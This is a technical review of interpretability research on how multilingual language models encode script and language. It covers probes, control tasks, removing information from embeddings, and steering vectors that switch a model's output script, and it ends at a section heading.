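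The same contrast explains why a straight boundary works for script. The common part k of Korean contexts moves all Hangul tokens in one direction. Tokens that contain a "y" have no such shared influence. "Quickly" has a "y" because it is an adverb, but the "y" in "gym" is unrelated to how the word is used. There is no single shift for a linear probe to find, but it can add up several weak clues, such as whether a word is an adverb. This may be how it succeeds on GPT-J. There may be hardly any clue to the fourth letter of a long word.

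### Models that receive the written form

Some models get the spelling directly. Shravan's byte-based Kronecker embeddings contain the written form before training begins. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) keeps each token's learned embedding and averages it with a second vector built from up to 16 bytes of the token's spelling. Each possible byte has a learned vector, which the model rotates by an amount that depends on the byte's position, so "on" and "no" give different sums. Sixteen bytes are enough for sixteen basic Latin letters, eight Cyrillic letters or five Hangul syllables.

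Pixel language models don't use tokens. They receive text as an image cut into patches 16 pixels wide, and learn by reconstructing hidden patches. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained such models on up to 16 languages in 10 scripts. They tested how well a logistic regression probe could identify a sentence's script from the average of its vectors, at the embedding layer and after each of the 12 layers above it. One test used new sentences in the 16 languages the probe was trained on, and the other used 32 further languages in seven of the same scripts.

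| Pretraining of the pixel model | Same 16 languages, all 13 layers | 32 further languages, early layers | 32 further languages, final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | Almost perfect | High | High |
| 4 languages, 4 scripts | Almost perfect | Perfect | Clear drop |
| 8 languages, 4 scripts | Almost perfect | Perfect | Clear drop |
| 8 languages, 8 scripts | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
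| 16 languages, 10 scripts | Almost perfect | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

Most of the errors in the final layers were Cyrillic text that the probe classified as Latin. Exposure to Cyrillic can't fully explain this, because all four multilingual models had trained on exactly one Cyrillic language, Ukrainian. A probe of the English-only model could distinguish Cyrillic, Thai and Hangul, even though the model had never trained on them, because the scripts look different in the image. XLM-RoBERTa's hidden states were less reliable on the 32 further languages. These probes used whole sentences, which contain far more evidence than one token, so their scores are not comparable with the 99% for XLM-RoBERTa's embeddings.

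Kesen and colleagues also measured whether sentences lie closer to others in the same language than to sentences in a different one. At the embedding layer, the 16-language model had a perfect score for four languages with four different scripts, but 0.95 for all 16 languages, because some share a script and look alike. Even for languages in different scripts, the score dropped sharply after the first layer, while the script probe stayed almost perfect. As in mT5, script can remain linearly separable after it no longer determines which vectors are close together.

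A token-based model can't learn a script from surrounding tokens if its tokenizer doesn't cover that script. XLM-RoBERTa turns most characters of N'Ko, a West African script, into the same "unknown" token, so they all share one embedding. When tested on sorting N'Ko sentences by topic, it scored 18.2, close to random. The smaller 16-language pixel model, which hadn't trained on N'Ko either, scored 60.1.

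## Can token embeddings tell languages apart, or only scripts?

Wen-Yi and Mimno's probes can't answer this question, because a LATIN probe puts English, Vietnamese and Swahili tokens in one class.

Token embeddings may distinguish languages as well as scripts. If a token's embedding reflects the texts it occurs in, Vietnamese tokens should have something in common, just as Hangul tokens do, because they mostly occur near other Vietnamese tokens. But languages that share a script also share tokens, such as "war" in English and German, so languages should be harder to tell apart than scripts.

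Experiments can separate language from script by comparing languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Portuguese, or one language written in two scripts, such as Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic.

| What the vectors mark | Spanish and Portuguese | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Script only | Mixed together | Separate |
| Language only | Separate | Mixed together |
| Both | Separate | Separate, but with something in common |

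### Identifying languages from frozen embeddings

The most direct evidence comes from *WordLlama Detect* (Miller, 2025), which presents a program that identifies the language of a text from the token embeddings of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The program looks up the embeddings but never runs Gemma's layers, so it has no information about context.

Miller's article of the same name (2026) gives the formula. Each token i gets a score for each of 148 languages:

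ℓᵢ = wᵢ(Weᵢ + b)

W has one row per language, so Weᵢ + b amounts to 148 linear probes applied to the same embedding. The number wᵢ is a weight that the program learns for each token, so that informative tokens count for more. The program then combines the tokens of a text by log-sum-exp pooling:

z = log Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ)

A softmax turns z into probabilities. The exponentials in the softmax cancel the logarithm, which leaves

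p(language k) = Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢₖ) / Σⱼ Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢⱼ)

Each token thus adds a positive amount to every language's total, and the prediction is the language with the largest total. Suppose a German text has two tokens, and only English and German are possible. "War" scores 1 for both languages, while "nicht" scores 0 for English and 5 for German. English gets e¹ + e⁰ = 3.7 and German gets e¹ + e⁵ = 151.1, so the probability of German is 98%. One distinctive token can decide the result, and the order of the tokens doesn't matter.

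Miller trained the program on labelled texts from the OpenLID-v2 collection, leaving the embeddings unchanged. The released version joins the embeddings of two Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its accuracy was 92.92% on the development set of FLORES+, which has about 1,000 sentences in each language. Accuracy was above 95% for 103 of the 148 languages.

Taken together, the embeddings of a sentence's tokens distinguish many languages that share a script. The labels include the script, as in eng_Latn for English and arb_Arab for Arabic, so a language with its own script is easy to identify, but script can't explain most of the score. The test has about the same number of sentences for each language, and a program that recognized only the script could be right about at most one language per script. Even if the 148 languages used 30 scripts, its accuracy couldn't exceed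 30/148, or about 20%.

### From sentences to single tokens

The result is weaker evidence about individual tokens, because small hints from many tokens add up over a sentence. Suppose a single token points to the correct one of two languages only 60% of the time. If the hints are independent and follow the normal distribution used earlier for script, 30 tokens together point to the correct language about 92% of the time. Miller advises against using the program on single words.

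Wen-Yi and Mimno tested each token with a probe that hadn't trained on it. In this test the sentences were new, but most tokens in the FLORES+ sentences will have occurred in the program's training texts. The program may therefore have learned the languages of common tokens one by one, without finding a direction that all Vietnamese tokens share. The larger Gemma model has 5,376 columns, enough for a linear classifier to fit any two-class labelling of 5,377 tokens in general position, and a few thousand common tokens make up much of any text. Training the same program on random vectors would show how much of the score comes from memorization, but Miller reports no such control.

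The token weights add little to this problem. A positive weight multiplies all 148 of a token's scores by the same number, so it can't change which language scores highest. A complete table of scores for Gemma's 262,000 tokens has about 39 million entries. With the larger model's embeddings alone, the program would have only about 800,000 numbers in W and 262,000 token weights to adjust, far too few to store an arbitrary table of that size.

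A student project offers some further evidence against memorization. In *LID evluation part 02*, Huynh (2026) retrained the program with other models' embeddings. Accuracy was 91.6% with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 alone and 91.4% with a 300-million-parameter Gemma model, whose vectors are several times narrower. A linear classifier can memorize fewer tokens with narrower vectors, so if memorization had produced most of the score, the smaller model should have done clearly worse. On 96 languages that both versions covered, accuracy was 88.0% with Qwen 3's embeddings and 92.5% with the larger Gemma's. Huynh had limited hardware and found the results sensitive to training settings, so this gap may not reflect the embeddings.

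A classifier can identify languages this well without a language model. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification*, by Burchell, Birch and colleagues, reports an average F1 of 0.93 across 201 languages for a classifier that uses no embeddings from a language model. The Gemma-based program has an average F1 of 0.927 across its 148 languages. The strings in a text evidently contain enough information to identify its language. The program shows that a linear map can recover that information from the embeddings, but not that the embeddings add to it.

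The program's finished table shows roughly how specific single tokens are to a language. To save space, Miller set small entries to zero, which removed 97.15% of all entries and barely reduced accuracy. This left an average of about four languages per token. Miller adds that about a third of the tokens, many of them single characters, are poor indicators of language and that this step effectively discards them. The other two thirds then have about six languages each on average. So a token's embedding typically seems to narrow the choice to a few languages rather than to one.

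Miller also shows a UMAP plot in which tokens cluster by language within larger groups by script. The plot uses the scores that the program learned in order to separate languages, not Gemma's embeddings themselves, so some clustering was to be expected.

### Languages that share a script

Results for individual languages show where sharing a script causes confusion. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the hidden states of each sentence's tokens in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They then trained logistic regression to identify the sentence's language, using 5,000 sentences for each of about 200 language varieties. At the first of the model's 16 layers, the average F1 was 0.91. Scores for ten of the languages were as follows:

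| Language | Script | F1 at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thai | Thai | 1.00 |
| German | Latin | 0.97 |
| French | Latin | 0.96 |
| English | Latin | 0.93 |
| Portuguese | Latin | 0.93 |
| Spanish | Latin | 0.93 |
| Italian | Latin | 0.91 |
| Galician | Latin | 0.88 |
| Asturian | Latin | 0.88 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.74 |

Thai is easy to identify because no other language in the dataset uses its script. The classifier confused Hindi with other Devanagari languages, but the Latin-script languages all scored well, including Galician and Asturian, close relatives of Portuguese and Spanish. Having close relatives in the same script seems to matter more than how many languages use the script.

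In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) probed languages that share a script. One of their datasets, NusaX, contains the same sentences in Indonesian, English and ten regional languages of Indonesia, all in Latin script. They averaged each sentence's vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A linear probe at the first layer identified the language with an F1 of 95.55; random guessing among twelve languages would be right about 8% of the time. Classifying each sentence by its nearest neighbours gave an F1 of only 65.79. As with script in mT5, a linear boundary can separate languages whose vectors are not neatly clustered.

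These scores come from layers that may already have mixed in some context, so they don't directly measure the embedding matrix. The closest evidence for an embedding matrix alone is the language subspace that Gonen and colleagues found in multilingual BERT, which only partly separated 15 languages.

Some sentences are correct in more than one language, and only the surrounding text can show which one the writer intended. Martins and Dunn collected 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). A tokenizer produces the same tokens for such a string in either language, so the embeddings are identical too, and a method that uses only those embeddings can't tell which language the string is in.

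Martins and Dunn conclude that the model tends to place these strings closer to Spanish, but in their table, 77% of the strings at layer 8 are closest to the average Portuguese sentence and only 23% to the average Spanish one. At layer 16, 68% are closest to French, though none of them is correct French. These figures cast doubt on the bias towards Spanish, but not on the separate result that a classifier can distinguish Spanish from Portuguese.

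### The jump after the embedding layer

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (Kim and Lee, 2025) seems to contradict all this. Kim and Lee trained probes to identify the language of English, Spanish, French, German and Chinese sentences at every layer of six models. At layer 0, the embedding layer, average accuracy was between 17.8% and 20.0%, no better than guessing among the five languages. After one layer, it was between 92.8% and 99.8%. Kim and Lee suggest that the first layer separates the languages.

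But they represented each sentence only by the vector of its final token. At layer 0, this vector is the token's embedding, which the rest of the sentence doesn't affect. If every sentence ends in the same token, all the layer 0 vectors are identical and no probe can do better than chance, no matter how much information about language the other embeddings contain. The next layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the final position, so accuracy has to jump.

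The individual scores at layer 0 suggest that this is what happened in at least two models:

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 20.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 16.7% | 2.4% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.8% | 34.6% | 26.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A probe that receives identical vectors must predict the same language for every sentence, so it scores 100% on that language and 0% on the other four. Over five training runs, a language's average score is therefore 20% times the number of runs in which the probe predicted it. The first two rows fit this pattern exactly. For OpenMath2, the probe would have predicted English in one run, French in two and German in two. Five runs for each layer and probe type is also consistent with the 2,680 experiments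 that Kim and Lee report for 268 layers and two types of probe.

The shared token is unlikely to be a full stop. Chinese sentences normally end in 。, which is a different token from the Western full stop, so a probe could have identified Chinese easily and scored about 40% overall. The shared token is more likely to be padding. Programs often process sentences in batches and fill the shorter ones with identical padding tokens, so code that reads the last position may find padding there. The other models' irregular scores indicate that their final vectors weren't all the same, but those scores also average near 20%.

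The low scores are therefore not evidence that embeddings lack information about language. A fair test would use the same sentences and average the embeddings of all tokens in each one. Averaging is the main difference between this study and those by Martins and Dunn and by Lopo and colleagues, which both found high scores from the first layer on.

The study's headline accuracy also doesn't match its table. Kim and Lee write that linear probes average 99.8% across all models, but the models' averages in the table range from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Layer 0 can't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-20B scores only 93.4% at layer 1 and 88.4% at the last layer. The abstract of a later workshop version (Kim and Lee, 2026, in *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*) omits the 99.8% figure but still presents the jump, now given as 73.5 to 80.7 points, as a sign that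 language information becomes accessible just after the embedding layer.

### Do language directions point to tokens of that language?

Kim and Lee also compared the probes with the models' vocabularies by computing the cosine similarity between each language's probe direction and the vector of every token in the output vocabulary. They assigned each token to the most similar direction, then took, for each language, the layer at which its direction had the most tokens. Their Match@Peak score is the share of those tokens that belong to the language, judged by their characters and accents.

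For Chinese, it averaged 16.43% in three models trained on a large amount of Chinese and 3.90% in two trained mostly on English. Kim and Lee attribute the fourfold difference to the training data, which they say shaped the geometry of the models' representations.

A simpler explanation is that the vocabularies contain different numbers of Chinese tokens. If the assignments were random, Match@Peak would equal the Chinese share of the vocabulary, whatever the direction. The table supports this explanation:

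| Model | Share of vocabulary assigned to Chinese | Chinese tokens among those assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4% | 15.7% |
| OpenR1-7B | 67.4% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9% | 4.1% |
| OpenMath2-8B | 53.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 31.0% | 6.0% |

The first three models share Qwen's tokenizer, and the next two share Llama's. Within each group, the last column hardly changes even when the number of assigned tokens nearly triples. If 16% of Qwen's vocabulary is Chinese, a direction that was assigned all the Chinese tokens first would have a match of about 69% in Qwen2.5-7B, since 16 is 69% of 23.1. The actual figure is 17.7%, close to what random assignment would give. The measure therefore seems to reflect mainly the vocabulary's contents and provides little evidence that the probes' language directions align with token embeddings.

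### One language in two scripts

Three studies from spring 2026 compared how hidden layers process the same sentences written in two scripts, and two of the studies reached opposite conclusions.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for units in Llama and Gemma models that respond to one particular language. They examined neurons, which are the individual numbers computed inside a layer, and features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a vector down into a few active components chosen from many thousands.

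For each unit, they estimated how often it is active in text of each language, then turned these rates into shares q that add up to 1. The spread of the shares is their entropy:

H = −Σ q log q

A unit equally active in four languages has entropy log 4, or 1.39, and a unit active in only one has entropy 0. Verma and colleagues selected the units with low entropy and called them language-associated. They selected these units separately for text in its native script and for the same text converted by software to Latin letters. They then measured the overlap of the two sets with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

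The overlap was typically below 0.3. For two sets of equal size, 0.3 means they share 46% of their units. Romanized text had almost no units in common with English. Shuffling the words of a sentence had much less effect, and overlaps were often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts such as Thai and Korean. Larger models could translate romanized text fairly well, so the low overlap isn't just due to models failing to understand it.

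Verma and colleagues conclude that the units are tied to script more than to language. If the units marked only script, romanized Hindi and English should share many of them, since both use Latin letters, but the result for English does not show this. This is partly because the selection discards units that respond to many Latin-script languages. The remaining units seem to be specific to a language in a particular script.

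Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, found much more overlap. Serbian has a nearly one-to-one mapping between its Latin and Cyrillic letters, so the script can change while the words stay the same. Karne took 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and ran them through five Gemma 3 models. The measure was again Jaccard similarity, but this time between all the sparse-autoencoder features active at the final token:

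| Pair of sentences | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, two scripts | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase, two scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated sentences, Serbian and English | 0.19 |

The overlap for identical sentences rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while for unrelated sentences it fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. If the sentences all end in a full stop, the final token is the same in both scripts, which would raise every figure for Serbian. The unrelated pairs control for this, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.28 must come from what the sentences share.

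The two results are compatible because Karne counts the features that concern meaning, while Verma and colleagues mostly exclude them. Suppose a sentence activates 100 features in each script, of which 70 concern its meaning and are the same in both, and 30 are specific to the script. The overlap of all active features is 70/130, or 0.54. But if only the script-specific features are selective enough to count as language-associated, the overlap of language-associated features is 0.

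The texts also differ. People write Serbian in both scripts every day, so a model can learn from plenty of examples of each. Verma and colleagues used software to produce their romanized text, which may look quite different from the informal spellings Hindi speakers use online.

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared Hindi and Arabic in their native scripts with naturally occurring romanized forms. They averaged each sentence's hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B and trained a probe to tell the two scripts apart. Its accuracy was close to chance in the early layers and nearly perfect in the later ones. The low early accuracy is surprising because the two versions of a sentence share hardly any tokens, and Wen-Yi and Mimno could read script from embeddings without context. This may be due to how the probe was fitted. If the vectors in the early layers are much smaller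 than those in later ones, the same training settings can leave a probe undertrained there. Repeating the probes with the vectors at each layer scaled to the same size would test this.

All three studies concern hidden layers, and Verma and colleagues explicitly exclude embedding layers from their analysis. A similar test on an embedding matrix could use Serbian again, by training a probe to separate Serbian from Russian on Cyrillic tokens and then testing whether the same direction separates Serbian from Polish on Latin tokens. If it did, that would be good evidence that the embeddings mark the language itself, because the two sets of tokens have no letters in common. If it didn't, the embeddings might still mark Serbian separately in each script, and a second probe trained on the Latin tokens could test this.

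## What does a high probe score prove, and does the model use the information?

A probe that separates Hangul tokens from all others shows that their embeddings differ in some consistent way. It doesn't show that the difference is large, or that the model's predictions depend on it. These are three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence so far for XLM-RoBERTa-XL and mT5-XL |
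|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can decode script from the embeddings | Accuracy on held-out tokens, compared with baselines | 99.24% and 93.32% |
| Script is prominent in the geometry | Nearest neighbours, clusters, or the share of variance along the script direction | Strong for XLM-RoBERTa-XL, weak for mT5-XL |
| The model relies on script information in the embeddings | A change in predictions when researchers alter the embeddings | None from the probes |

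In the earlier geometric model, one of the first two claims can be true without the other. The script direction accounts for a²/(1 + a²) of each embedding's squared length, and a probe identifies the script perfectly whether that share is 4% (a = 0.2) or 80% (a = 2).

Lopo and colleagues found a real example in LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained to give translations similar vectors. At its last layer, a linear probe still identified the language of sentences from a collection covering about 200 languages with an F1 of 70.89, while classifying the same sentences by their nearest neighbours gave an F1 of 3.92.

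### Baselines

The script label comes from a token's characters, so a short program that reads the characters can reproduce it with 100% accuracy. The probe's 99% accuracy is interesting only because XLM-RoBERTa never received the characters.

At the other extreme, a probe of an untrained embedding matrix should score 50%, give or take about 3 points for 1,200 test tokens. Each row is a random draw unrelated to the token's spelling, so nothing the probe learns from some rows helps it with others. A clearly higher score would mean the setup has a mistake, such as the same token appearing in both the training and test sets. By contrast, Belinkov notes that probes of hidden states can do well even on randomized networks, because random features of a text still carry a lot of information about it.

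Simple word vectors, computed from which tokens occur near each other, would be a more demanding baseline. If the embeddings learn script from neighboring tokens, these vectors should contain it too. If a probe trained on them also reached 99%, the original probe would have found a regularity of multilingual text that almost any method picks up, rather than something specific to XLM-RoBERTa.

### Control tasks

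A probe can also score well by memorizing, and the random labels mentioned earlier show how much. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict a word's part of speech from hidden states. They gave every distinct English word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

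| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally good at the real task, but the network could have got there largely by memorizing words.

Memorizing works here because common words occur in both the training and the test sentences. If a share s of the test items also occurred in training, and guessing is right with probability c, the best possible score on the control task is

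s + (1 − s)c

Each token occurs once in a vocabulary, so no test token appears in the training folds. That makes s 0 and the control score 50%. Selectivity would then be 49.24 points for XLM-RoBERTa-XL and 43.32 for mT5-XL. These values are the accuracies minus 50 points, so they add no information.

The control task suggested earlier, which gives each word family one random label, avoids this problem. With random folds, the probe could score above chance by recognizing test tokens related to training tokens. If it did so for a share q of the test tokens and guessed the rest, it would score q + (1 − q)/2.

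Suppose it scored 70%, so that q is 0.4. In the real task, the probe would presumably get those 40% of tokens right through their relatives. XLM-RoBERTa-XL's accuracy on the other 60% would then be (0.9924 − 0.4)/0.6, or 98.7%, and mT5-XL's would be 88.9%. So even heavy leakage between folds could not explain the high scores, though correcting for it would widen the gap between the models.

Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), pointing out that the optimal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table. The table returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. This objection explains why labels assigned per token are useless for the embedding matrix, but it doesn't affect labels assigned per word family, because a lookup table of tokens would score 50% on those.

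Another problem is that the control score depends on the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used a randomly initialized model. Hewitt and Liang saw a similar effect between two layers of the same model. The first layer gave slightly better part-of-speech accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read there. A difference in selectivity between XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 could likewise mean only that one model places near-duplicates closer together.

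Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Without using the vectors, 1,200 balanced binary labels take 1,200 bits. With them, the sender can transmit the labels in blocks, retraining the probe after each block and using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. A property that a probe learns from 50 tokens then takes fewer bits than one that requires 1,000, even if both reach 99% accuracy. This measure could distinguish between models whose probe accuracies are all close to 100%.

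### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe separately from the model, so it can learn to read information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which probes could predict a property from the model's vectors even though that property could not help the model with its task.

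In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. Linear probes of the hidden states could also identify the colours, sizes and materials of the other objects with near-perfect accuracy, although the correct answer didn't depend on them. Keeping such details makes sense for a general-purpose model, since a later question could ask about any of them, but it means that a high probe score is weak evidence that the model uses the information in any particular prediction.

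### Amnesic probing

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can remove that information and see whether the model gets worse. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, an English model that predicts words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method Gonen and colleagues used to find multilingual BERT's language subspace, and kept removing directions until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label.

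Any damage to a vector can worsen a model's predictions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT then predicted the right word at the last layer. Its accuracy starts at 94% because the input included the word.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words right, untouched | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
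|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Broad part of speech clearly matters to the model's predictions. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the removal hadn't destroyed much else. A probe also found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information didn't lower the model's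 accuracy.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with how important a property is, and report a rank correlation of only 0.085. That correlation is weak evidence because it covers only six properties, and the number of directions removed varies from 22 to 738 of BERT's 768. The phrase-boundary result alone shows that a model need not use information a probe can read. But that result covers only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

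In other interventions, models did use the information that probes detect. Belinkov describes a study by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, though its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed.

### How precise is the removal?

INLP removes information imprecisely. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer compared it with two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). In two of their three cases, removing random directions hurt the model more than INLP did, so INLP gave no evidence that the model used the information. This didn't happen with the newer methods, which also let the model recover better once it had the correct labels back.

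Mean projection, the simpler of the two, suits a question such as "Hangul or not?", because it removes a single direction. Let μ₁ be the average Hangul embedding, μ₀ the average of equally many other embeddings, and u the vector of length 1 that points from μ₀ to μ₁. Each embedding e becomes

e′ = e − (u·e)u

The two classes now have the same average vector, so any linear score w·e′ + b also has the same average for both. The logistic loss is convex, so spreading the scores around their average can only increase it. The best linear probe therefore gives every token a probability of one half, whatever its vector. This result is exact for the tokens used to compute the averages and approximate for others.

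That limitation probably matters in practice. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, took the hidden states of four models for maths problems in eleven languages. They computed the ten directions in which the language averages differ, removed them from the hidden states for a second set of problems, and tested two kinds of probe:

| Directions removed | Probe trained before removal | Probe retrained after removal |
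|---|---|---|
| Ten from the language averages | 24–36% in three models, 95% in the fourth | 100% |
| Ten of high variance, chosen without language labels | 19–36% in three models, 99% in the fourth | 100% |
| Ten at random | 100% | 100% |

The old probes failed in three models, but new probes still identified the language with at least 99.7% accuracy in every setting tested. So when an existing probe fails after an attempt to remove language information, that information may still be there.

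Punglia and colleagues conclude that these subspaces don't contain all the language information. The argument about averages suggests a narrower conclusion. Removing the ten directions makes all eleven averages equal on the problems used to compute them, so no linear probe could do better than guessing on those problems. The second set of problems must differ between languages along other directions. Removing a better subspace, estimated from more varied text, might eliminate much more of the language information.

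The table also shows that random directions are a weak control. A hundred random directions out of several thousand hold only about 3% of a vector's squared length, so removing them changes little. Removing high-variance directions is a fairer comparison, and in this experiment it disrupted the old probes about as much as removing the language directions did.

### Removing script from an embedding matrix

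The same test would be cheap to run on an embedding matrix, since the projection is a single operation on a table. For Hangul, it could go like this:

1. Compute u from half of the word families in the vocabulary.
2. Remove u from every row of the matrix.
3. Train a new probe on the other half, with cross-validation. If it still scores well above 50%, remove further directions.
4. Run the altered model on Korean and English text. Record how well it predicts hidden tokens and how often its predictions are in the right script.
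5. Repeat step 4 after removing random directions, and after removing high-variance directions that take away as much squared length.
6. In a model with weight tying, alter the matrix only where the model reads tokens, then only where it scores them, then in both places.

Nobody seems to have published this test for script in XLM-RoBERTa or mT5. Gonen and colleagues came closest, with language instead of script. They ran multilingual BERT on English sentences and removed its language subspace from the embedding matrix where the model scores tokens, from the last hidden states, or from both. They then looked at the ten likeliest tokens at 6,000 positions:

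| Language subspace removed from | English words among the ten | Similarity in meaning to the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.3% | 0.471 |
| Embedding matrix | 52.0% | 0.443 |
| Last hidden states | 48.4% | 0.460 |
| Both | 41.4% | 0.438 |

Many English words disappeared from the predictions, but the meaning stayed nearly the same. For "mother", the new predictions included the German "mutter" and the Russian "мать". The model's input included the original word, and altering the matrix lowered the share of top-ranked predictions that were English only from 92.1% to 90.6%.

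The effect follows from how the model scores tokens. The score of token i is eᵢ·h, and removing the language direction u from the token's row subtracts (u·eᵢ)(u·h) from that score. Suppose u·eᵢ is 0.5 for English tokens and −0.5 for others, and u·h is 2 in English text. Removing u then takes away a 2-point advantage that every English token had over the others, which had multiplied its odds against each of them by exp(2), or about 7.4.

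This is good evidence that multilingual BERT uses language directions in its embedding matrix when it chooses a word. Gonen and colleagues didn't compare the result with removing random directions, and their 20 rounds with 15 languages could remove up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. Still, removing random directions would be unlikely to replace English words with their translations. The experiment doesn't test whether the model also uses the language directions when it reads input, because the input still went through the original matrix.

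*The Birth of Bias* (2022) uses INLP to remove gender, rather than script or language, from the input embeddings of an English language model, then measures the effect on gender bias in a sentence-similarity task. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) removes linguistic properties from BERT's vectors and from older static word embeddings, and retrains only the output layer before measuring how well each model predicts words. Retraining the output layer would be useful for script too, because it separates the effect of losing information from the effect of changing the vectors' form.

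### Changing a model's output script

Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing one. In *The Latin Substrate*, the source of the script probes in the previous section, Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the hidden states of 900 sentences in native script and of the same sentences romanized, separately for Hindi and Arabic. They added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at every layer while the model wrote its answer. A moderate multiple was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B switch scripts in most of its answers. For example, it gave a sensible answer in romanized Hindi to a question written in Devanagari.

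Switching from Latin to the native script worked more reliably than the reverse. A vector averaged over Hindi and Arabic also turned Greek, Thai and Cyrillic output into Latin script. Applied in the opposite direction, the vector had no single target script, and sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic. It seems to represent the difference between Latin and other scripts.

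Gurgurov and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model responsible. They tested attention heads, which are components that copy information between positions in a text. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. They ran the model on a romanized Hindi prompt but replaced the output of chosen heads with the same heads' output for the Devanagari version. Replacing the output of five heads throughout the answer switched it to Devanagari for all 70 prompts. These heads were all in layers 20 to 30. Replacing the output of five random heads had no effect. The switch from Devanagari to Latin succeeded 77% of the time, and the effects of single heads were small and spread across the model.

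These heads are enough to switch the script, but they are mostly not needed to keep an answer in the prompt's script. When Gurgurov and colleagues silenced the top ten heads, 80% of answers to Devanagari prompts stayed in Devanagari.

Gurgurov and colleagues don't explain in the main text or appendix why their script probes start near chance in Llama-3.1-8B, nor do they give the probes' training settings. They attribute the high accuracy at most layers of the two Aya-Expanse models to overfitting, but overfitting lowers accuracy on held-out sentences. If they scored the probes on the training sentences, a linear probe could separate the 1,800 vectors in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, so a score near chance would mean that the Llama probes had hardly been trained. The low early scores are therefore poor evidence that script is missing from the embeddings or the first layers.

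*Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models* (2026), by Shim and colleagues, reports the same kind of control in models that transcribe speech, such as OpenAI's Whisper. Adding a script vector could make a model write Italian in Cyrillic. The input is audio, which has no script, so the vector can't reflect the input's script.

### Changing a model's output language

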